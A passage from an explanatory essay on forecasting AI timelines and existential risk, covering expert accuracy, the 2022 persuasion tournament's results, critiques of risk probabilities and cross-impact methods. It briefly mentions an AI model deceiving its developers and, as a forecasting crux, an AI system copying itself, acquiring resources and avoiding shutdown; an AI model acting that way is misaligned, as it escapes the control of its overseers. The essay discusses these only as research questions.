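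In one of the studies he cites, psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates listened to short interviews with three clients and predicted how each client would fill out personality tests. The trainees did as well as the psychologists, and both did better than the undergraduates. In another, an economist checked 90 stock market forecasts by an editor of *The Wall Street Journal* who had a reputation for being right, and found that 45 were correct.

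Armstrong thought experts were useful for assessing the present situation, and he said his theory might not hold in every field. Most of his evidence came from finance, with some from psychology. Shanteau later listed stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the professions that perform badly, so Armstrong had largely tested experts in fields where they would be expected to do poorly.

In politics, Tetlock's results support him. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge beyond roughly that of an attentive reader of good newspapers adds little benefit. The evidence on technology is slightly more favorable to experts. George Wise examined 1,556 American predictions from 1890 to 1940 about technology and its social, economic and political effects, and found that people with experience in the relevant field did a little better than outsiders. The mechanics in the fault tree experiment had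 a similar modest advantage over laypeople.

A second doctorate is unlikely to help a forecaster much with an unpredictable question. But Armstrong's studies show that some knowledge is better than none, and a forecaster with no exposure to the field may fall below even his modest threshold.

### The database of AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala found almost the same spread in experts' and non-experts' AI timelines (26 and 27 years), which seemed to show that knowledge of AI made no difference. Their 95 timelines came from 257 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of MIRI had collected.

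But the spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a correction published by AI Impacts, that the analysis almost certainly used a column about how people arrived at their predictions. One possible entry, "expert authority", seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons for their view and laypeople who relied on what experts said. The analysis counted the 62 predictions with this label as expert and the other 33 as non-expert, though some of those 33 came from experts who had given arguments. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups.

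Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. We therefore cannot use the figures of 26 and 27 years to judge whether experts and non-experts differ. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, separating researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the full range of human abilities, from other AI researchers.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
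|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they look quite different from one another. That doesn't show which group is most accurate.

Two of the original findings did not depend on the mislabelled column. The predictions as a whole are spread over decades and show no sign of converging. They also cluster 15 to 25 years after the date they were made, as do the predictions that have already failed. Someone who hears that AI is 20 years away therefore can't tell from the number alone whether this prediction is better than the failed ones.

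### Effort and insight

Forecasting is difficult partly because it is much easier to predict when some achievements will happen than others. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that take "grind", sustained work along a known path, from goals that need "insight", an idea nobody has had yet.

A company that digs a 5-kilometre tunnel at 100 metres a month will need 50 months. It can measure how much is left as it digs, and correct its estimate if the rock is harder than expected. When a problem needs an idea that no one has had yet, nobody can measure how much work remains. Mathematicians have tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, for more than 150 years, and they cannot work out from those attempts how many more years they will need.

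Suppose researchers have a 4% chance each year of finding the idea they need. They have an even chance of finding it within 17 years, but a forecaster who wants to be 80% sure of including the right date has to give a range from under 3 years to about 56. If ten years pass without success and the yearly chance is still 4%, her forecast will be another 17 years from that point, with the same range.

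A constant yearly chance of developing human-level AI would be a more charitable explanation of why it has so often seemed about 20 years away. If the chance is constant, it is reasonable for the forecast date to keep moving back. But nobody knows the yearly chance, and it is still a mistake to state the date without the range.

Most goals need both effort and new ideas. A forecaster who uses the growth of computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive assumes that effort will be enough, while others insist that researchers still lack important ideas. Armstrong and colleagues think the best case for effort alone is the plan to scan and simulate a human brain, because its proponents can list the steps. An expert who gives a date for AI by any route should say which ideas, if any, are still missing.

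### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that software would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The profession grew instead. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places for radiologists, about 1,200, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. By then, regulators had cleared hundreds of AI programs for radiology, and many radiologists used them. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

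Few people knew more than Hinton about how well software would learn to read images. But whether to train radiologists also depends on what else radiologists do, who is responsible when software misses a tumour, and how many scans doctors order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radiologists spend 40% of the week reading scans and that software halves this. Each then needs 20% less time for the same patients. If the number of patients rises by 25%, hospitals will need as many radiologists as before.

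Hinton's forecast therefore contained both errors that critics complain about. He treated the work around the scan as fixed, or left it out, and he was not an expert in the fields that work belonged to. A health economist would have known more about the demand for scans, and a radiologist could have said how she spent her week, but neither could have judged how fast the software would improve.

A forecast of AI catastrophe spans even more fields. An AI researcher may know how a model could come to deceive its developers, but whether governments would react in time is a political question. Tetlock studied the kind of experts who specialize in such questions.

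### Selection and self-interest

People who think human-level AI is a century away are unlikely to spend their careers trying to build it. This may be why AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Even if each of them is honest and well informed, their average forecast could be too early because the doubters chose other work. Researchers who study AI catastrophe also select themselves, since people who think the risk is negligible have little reason to study it. Armstrong and colleagues also mention that experts who publish predictions may differ from those who don't, though they know of only one piece of evidence for this.

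Experts may also have money or reputation at stake. An employee with shares in an AI company gains if investors expect rapid progress, and a charity that works on AI risk raises money more easily if donors are worried. Even without such motives, people judge their own projects badly. According to Armstrong and colleagues, project managers are often good at estimating how long other people's work will take, but not their own. Scott Armstrong describes six Michigan hospitals that commissioned forecasts of how many beds they would need. Whenever the forecasts disagreed with the administrators' expectations, the administrators followed their expectations, and the hospitals ended up with 50% too many beds.

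But outsiders have biases too. Futurists were almost as likely as AGI researchers to expect AI within 10 to 25 years, and an author can sell books by being alarming or by being the only one who isn't. Ignoring everyone with a stake in the answer can also exclude the people who know the work best. Radiologists had an obvious interest in believing that hospitals would still need them, but they were closer to the truth on that point than Hinton was.

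The kind of stake a forecaster has also matters. In a 1971 study that Scott Armstrong cites, sportswriters predicted football scores a little better than academics did, and bookmakers did slightly better than the sportswriters. Bookmakers have the most money at stake, but they lose it when they are wrong. Someone who raises money on a forecast for 2045 will have spent it long before anyone can check the forecast.

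## What forecasting tournaments on AI have found

Tournaments improved short-range political forecasts by scoring them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, run by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, tried the same approach on human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

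The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Karger describes its four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024):

1. Each participant made forecasts alone and explained them in writing.
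2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Every participant estimated the risks to humanity and answered a random selection of shorter-range questions. Team members voted on whose explanations had helped them most, and the winners received cash. For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. The idea is that someone who doesn't know what the others think will do best by working out the true answer and assuming the others will do the same.

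### The estimates for AI

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts. "Catastrophe" means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
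| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control at about 0.004%, so the experts did not give higher numbers for everything frightening. Base rates are easiest to find for these dangers. For nuclear war, the experts put the chance of extinction at 0.5% and the superforecasters put it at 0.07%.

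The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about how AI would affect the world than about how fast it would improve. The experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected one in 2060. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

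A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could do all human work. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who replied raised their estimated probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen once such systems existed.

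Participants disagreed partly about how people would react. In the teams' written summaries, some argued that people would defend themselves and keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Others answered that people would hand over control anyway because it would be so much more efficient. The summaries also included a logistical argument that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing the millions of people who live in very remote places.

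Few participants changed their minds over months of argument. Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger hesitates to attribute even these changes to persuasion, since AI was also in the news at the time.

Neither group is necessarily typical. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk may not think like their colleagues. But the selection could also work the other way. Karger says that the most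 worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks, and that three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time.

### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups of participants had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

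| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the four ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four happened largely because language models improved very quickly, so a forecaster would have done well or badly on all of them depending on whether they foresaw that. If we count the four as a single test, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

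The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate on AI, which moved fast, and less accurate on climate technology, which moved slowly. The AI experts may have understood their field better. Or experts may tend to expect fast progress in the technologies they study, and in AI this happened to be right.

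Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst participant groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. But predicting no change would have failed on all four AI outcomes. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

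The superforecasters were generalists, yet they did as well as the specialists. This doesn't show that domain knowledge is worthless, because they had months to read and, in the later stages, shared teams with experts whose knowledge they could use.

A sample of educated members of the public, who had no such help, did far worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. This suggests that some combination of knowledge, practice and effort matters a great deal, but it doesn't show which of the three matters. The results are evidence against the strong version of the second criticism, that only specialists can make useful forecasts. On questions two or three years ahead, a good forecaster can apparently learn enough in a few months to match a specialist.

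### Why accuracy did not predict views on long-range risk

The organizers could not use the short-range results to decide whose long-range estimates to believe, though they had hoped to. When the institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy, the most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the rest, and every correlation between accuracy and a long-range risk estimate was close to zero.

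One reason is that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had similar median short-range forecasts, according to a comparison by Karger's team. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in an interview before the scoring that he expected a muddled result. If two people both give a 70% chance that an AI will pass some test by 2024, we can't use the result to judge which of them is right about 2100.

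The long-range estimates also rest on different premises from the short-range ones. To estimate the risk of extinction from a test score, a forecaster needs views on whether developers can control far more capable systems, how governments will respond and how quickly companies will hand over important work to AI. The short-range AI results don't bear directly on any of these questions. Karger adds that economists still disagree about why countries' economies grew in the past, even though they have all the data.

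*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less flattering explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and they overestimated how worried other people were. We would expect this if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result could prove them wrong. But an unbiased forecaster who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than today's would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

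The AI experts' better record on AI benchmarks is not enough reason to accept their 3% estimate. It is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, which does raise the risk. But when the survey asked forecasters to assume that AI would do all human work by 2070, the typical superforecaster's estimate rose only to 1%. That left a six-fold disagreement with the experts, which their record on benchmarks does little to resolve.

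Reciprocal scores, which measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts, were meant to indicate early who was reliable. In both groups, the people with the highest scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but that group had only five people, and nobody has shown that people who are good at predicting other participants' forecasts are also good at predicting the distant future. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and often discuss forecasts together.

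The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The participants may not have argued hard enough. Some complained that discussion in comment threads was slow, and one recalled waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting his own reasoning by then. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI for eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls.

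Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were domain experts concerned about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, or by other people in effective altruism. The institute wanted to know why people disagree, so it did not try to find typical experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

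| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Here an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

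Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The participants then looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change somebody's estimate for 2100. The study gives an invented example of a good one. A concerned participant starts at 25%. She thinks some reassuring event 20% likely, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. Her average is unchanged, because

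0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A forecaster who expects to end up at 20% should say 20% now, so a crux can narrow a disagreement only because each side expects the answer to change the other's forecast.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned participants would worry less if years passed without such a finding. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Economic effects and most AI capabilities, which are the subject of much of the public debate, were weaker cruxes.

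Over longer periods the groups nearly agreed. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. But they disagreed about when AI would have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

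Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The institute found different starting points behind it. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are base rates of a sort, and neither group could show that the other had chosen the wrong cases. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight.

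More time might have helped. Karger doubts it, because by the end participants were following each other's reasoning closely and had still barely changed their views.

### Repeating the forecasts

Forecasts about AI can go out of date quickly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, and experts predicted $65 million. By September 2024, Karger expected both figures to be too low. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the accuracy results, it said it was preparing a panel of experts to forecast AI progress repeatedly. Karger points out that economists already have something similar in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s.

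A panel's dates are easy to misread if they carry a condition. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that AI will outperform professionals at every kind of desk work before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that this will happen by 2050. She then thinks it

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

likely by 2050. On an all-things-considered forecast, her median date is later than 2050.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

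Narayanan and Kapoor regard the 2022 tournament as the best exercise of its kind but think governments should ignore its estimates of extinction risk. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there are only a few ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and that none of them works for extinction risk from AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past cases. For example, an insurer prices car insurance using the accidents of similar drivers, and defining "similar" differently might change the price by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

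Forecasters can calculate the risk from asteroids using theory, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extend the pattern to large ones. Forecasters have no agreed theory of how AI will progress or how people will govern it. Attempts to calculate how much computing a human-level AI needs depend on shaky assumptions about the brain, and they don't address loss of control.

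Forecasters are left with judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on the chart. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely extinction by AI was, their median answer was 2%. It then showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only "very unlikely" both times. Nobody had tried this on experts or superforecasters when Karger described it in 2024, and people used to working with probabilities would presumably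 change their answers less.

Finally, a forecaster can point to a record of accurate forecasts on similar questions. The questions must be similar because accurate election forecasts give us no reason to believe the same person's prediction that aliens will land next year. Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting found that past forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and that researchers usually had no simple method to compare their forecasts with.

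### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Even a long record says little about very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, and none happens. If she is right, the probability of such a quiet record is

0.99^100 = 37%,

so it is no surprise. If the true rate were 3%, the probability would be 0.97^100, or 5%. A hundred quiet cases are therefore fair evidence against 3%, but they can hardly separate 1% from one in a million. It would take about 300 to make 1% look equally doubtful. Human extinction offers only one case, with nobody left to score it if it happens.

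Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but the second never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts before the first could be 95% sure of having the better Brier score. The number is so large because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and raising those forecasts to 1% adds only 0.00003 to their squared error on average.

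But they have the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get luckier questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. A similar calculation then gives roughly 80,000 forecasts, of which only about 800 concern events with a true probability below 1%. A researcher could run that study by asking only about such events.

Karger's group has begun testing ways of asking people about small probabilities, using questions with known answers. In an interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The real figure is about 1 in 50,000. One example is too little evidence, but with enough questions of this kind researchers can find out which ways of asking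 produce better answers. The more serious problem for policy is that they cannot find out this way whether someone who is good at judging the risk of bee stings is also good at judging the risk of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to study AI. They add that some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who says 0% about something that happens, so an uncertain forecaster will lean towards the top of her range. Their point about selection is strong, and the tournament's recruitment supports it for the experts. Their point about scoring is weaker, because a forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 2% are equally likely to be right should say about 1%, which is close to the top of her range but is also the probability she would bet on.

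### Whether governments can do without an estimate

Karger's main reply is that policymakers already rely on such forecasts without stating them. When a legislature holds hearings on AI and extinction, its members assume the risk is large enough to deserve their time. If they wrote down a number, others could say whether it seemed too high or too low.

Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 1%, since

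0.01 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

If a government weighs costs against benefits and rejects the rule because all estimates are unreliable, it has in effect estimated the chance at below 1%, and nobody can examine that estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government doesn't have to weigh things this way. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want the restriction must first justify their estimate of the risk. A government that follows this principle can reject the rule without assuming anything about the size of the risk. The principle has less force against measures that restrict nobody, such as paying for safety research, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay replied that such policies should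 also help if the risk is high. He added that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and that it would probably make things worse.

Karger suggests that governments try both the experts' and the superforecasters' figures to see whether the decision changes, rather than choose between the two groups. He warns that the truth may lie outside the range of both. The rule above fails at a 0.4% chance and passes at 3%, so the government should admit that it doesn't know whether the rule passes. If the rule cost $100 million, it would pass at both. The participants agreed more about action than about risk. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice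 as likely as an AI one.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a risk forecast can be low because it assumes people will act to reduce the risk, a problem that better scoring would not solve. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it and might well succeed, so a forecast that included this effort could be close to zero. It would be absurd to cancel the effort because of that forecast. We can avoid the confusion for asteroids by calculating the risk without human action, but we can't do this for AI, because people build the systems, and making them do what their users want is part of making a product that sells.

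The tournament asked for all-things-considered forecasts, so the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of AI extinction already includes the effect of whatever regulation and caution they expected. A minister who took that number as a reason to do nothing would be removing some of the precautions that made it so low. Probabilities of AI extinction can still be useful to a government deciding on a law if they are conditional, such as the chance of a catastrophe with the law and the chance without it.

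## Methods for improving forecasts of technology risk

A forecaster who gives a government one probability with a law and another without it has to make both fit the rest of her forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she sees a 30% chance that a delivery drone will kill somebody on the ground in the next two years. She also sees a 50% chance that lawmakers will ban flights over houses in the third year, rising to 80% if a drone has killed somebody. These figures already fix the chance of a ban if nobody dies, because the 50% has to be the weighted average of the two cases:

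0.5 = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × P(ban given no death).

If a forecaster puts the overall chance of a ban at 50% and the chance of no death at 70%, and the case with a death contributes 24 percentage points to the total, then the chance of a ban without a death must be 0.26/0.7, or about 37%. If she would have said 50% instead, the overall chance would be 59%, so she has to change at least one of her numbers. If she had put the overall chance at 20%, no figure for the case without a death would have been consistent with it, because the case with a death already contributes more than that.

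This check takes a minute and needs no data. Numbers that pass it can still all be wrong.

### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer extended this kind of reasoning to many events in 1966. They began with a game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum company gave away as a promotional gift. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to see whether the event happened, and if it did, the back of the card told them how to change the chances of other events. In 1968 Gordon and Hayward wrote a computer program that played the game many times over. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, sets out the procedure as it later developed:

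1. Experts list the events that matter, usually between 10 and 40.
2. They estimate the probability of each event by some future year.
3. For every pair, they estimate how likely one event would be if the other happened, and check that the figures are possible together.
4. The program converts probabilities to odds, p/(1 − p), and works out how much each event multiplies the odds of every other. In the drone example, a death raises the odds of a ban from 1 to 4, so the multiplier is 4. If nobody dies, the multiplier is 0.59.
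5. The program picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's probability, the event happens.
6. It adjusts the odds of the other events accordingly, picks another event, and continues until it has dealt with them all. That is one possible future.
7. It repeats this thousands of times. The share of futures that contain an event is the event's new probability.

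The experts can then change one doubtful estimate and run the program again. If the results hardly change, they don't need to spend more time on that estimate. They can test a policy in the same way.

The method directly corrects for assumptions that are held fixed, but its results are easy to misread. In Gordon's example about the chemical industry, experts estimated a 20% chance that companies would get declining returns from conventional research, or 5% if chemists came to do much of their research on computers. Yet when Gordon made the computer research certain and ran the program again, the result was 13%. The likely reason is that the program took events in random order. In about half of the runs, it would have dealt with the declining returns before it reached the computer research, so their probability would still have been 20%. Averaging 20% and 5% gives 12.5%, which is close to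 Gordon's result. Taking events in the order in which they would really happen avoids this problem.

The same example contains two estimates that cannot both be conditional probabilities. The experts thought that a boom in plastics would make government intervention more likely (30% instead of 20%), and that intervention would make the boom less likely (10% instead of 15%). Each figure passes Gordon's check, but the chance that both events happen is 4.5% (0.15 × 0.30) using the first estimate and 2% (0.20 × 0.10) using the second. If learning of one event raises the probability of another, learning of the second must also raise the probability of the first. The experts had presumably answered a different but sensible question about what each event would cause.

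Ten events require 90 conditional estimates and 40 events require 1,560, and Gordon admits that people may lose attention before they finish. The estimates also cover only pairs of events. For example, if a foreign ban on drones would double the odds of a ban at home, the program would multiply the odds by 8 after both a death and a foreign ban, putting the chance at 89%. That estimate is too high if lawmakers would respond to either event but the other would not influence them further.

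Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, point out that simulation is a poor way to study rare disasters, because a scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000 turns up only about once in 10,000 runs. Their method calculates a probability for every combination of outcomes and finds the closest fit when experts' estimates conflict. They tried it on the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces and report that it helped people explore possible futures, which is useful but does not measure the method's accuracy.

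Gordon wrote in 1994 that nobody had proved conditional estimates more accurate than unconditional ones. The best reason to use conditional estimates is that they make experts state how they think one event affects another. A forecaster can get most of that benefit by estimating only the three or four strongest links between events.

### Conditional questions and conditional trees

Forecasting websites use conditional pairs to ask about links between events. A conditional pair is two questions about how likely an outcome is, one assuming that an earlier event happens and the other assuming that it doesn't. Only the question whose condition comes true can be scored, so people have little reason to work hard on a question whose condition they think unlikely.

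The best event to condition a forecast on is one that will be settled soon and would change the forecast a lot. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI experts to find such events. The resulting tree branches at each event, and each branch has its own probability of the final outcome, which in this study was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Eight superforecasters then made conditional forecasts, which showed how much they expected learning whether each event happened to change their estimate of the probability of extinction. On average, questions from the trees that would have an answer by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

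The study had only eight judges, though the difference is unlikely to be chance alone (p = 0.025). The measure also depends on the judges' beliefs. If all eight misunderstood how AI could become dangerous, they would rate the wrong events as informative. The study therefore supports using the trees to find better questions, but it can't show whether the final estimates improve. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question and four of the conditional pairs to the public.

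A pair of answers to conditional questions can also show how a forecaster thinks the world works. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* proposes such questions for emerging technologies, where experts often disagree about causes as well as probabilities. Two people may both give a 10% chance of a disaster, but if only one would change her estimate after a new law, they have different theories of what the danger is.

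### Scenarios as a check for inconsistent futures

Writing a scenario can reveal reactions that a table of probabilities leaves out. The writer goes through a forecast month by month and asks who would notice each change and what they would do about it. Someone who did this for Gloor's world of full hospitals and busy restaurants would probably notice that people would stop eating out as the hospitals filled.

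A scenario can be useful even if nobody believes it will happen. In 2001, American officials simulated a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. They learned that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would disagree about what to do. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a report for the Brookings Institution, cites the exercise as an example of what scenarios do well.

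Scenarios can distort forecasts of technology risk. Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, but people tend to judge a detailed scenario more probable, an error called the conjunction fallacy. A frightening scenario may also stop people from thinking about its probability at all. Once planners have worked through one scenario, they tend to measure other possibilities against it.

Montgomery and Nelson borrow an example from Nancy Kanwisher. In 1960, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for it meant keeping weapons ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental war more likely.

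One recommendation for keeping scenarios realistic is to change as little about the future as possible and assume only capabilities that already exist. This rightly allows for the time a government needs to buy and test a new weapon. But following the rule too closely produces what Brooks calls a Hollywood scenario, in which one new thing appears in an otherwise unchanged world. The rule also excludes machine learning methods that don't exist yet, which is itself a bold assumption for a scenario set ten years ahead.

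Writing a scenario can help a forecaster notice a reaction she had missed, but it can also make a disaster seem more likely just because it is easier to picture. She can reduce this bias by writing down her probabilities before she writes the scenario. If she later wants to double one of them, she can check whether the scenario revealed a reaction she had missed, which would be a reason to change the number, or only made the disaster more vivid.

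### Testing a trend on a different past

Armstrong and colleagues tested Moore's law by asking whether the trend would have survived a slightly different past. A model by the economist Robin Hanson does worse on this test. He treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions and uses their timing to predict the next one, which AI would probably bring about. But climate or geography could have confined early humans to a few places and delayed farming. The ancient Greeks might have begun an industrial revolution, or Europe might have lacked coal and begun one much later. If the dates could have been so different, it is hard to see why they should help predict the next revolution. A defender of the model has to argue that these alternative histories were less possible than they seem.

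The test identifies assumptions, and using it requires some knowledge of history. Armstrong and colleagues present it as new and offer no evidence that trends that pass it make better forecasts. A trend can also pass easily and still end. Moore's law does well on the test, but a forecaster in 2000 could not have worked out how soon smaller transistors would stop saving power by imagining changes to the past, and would have needed a chip engineer's help.

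### Dividing a question among people who know the parts

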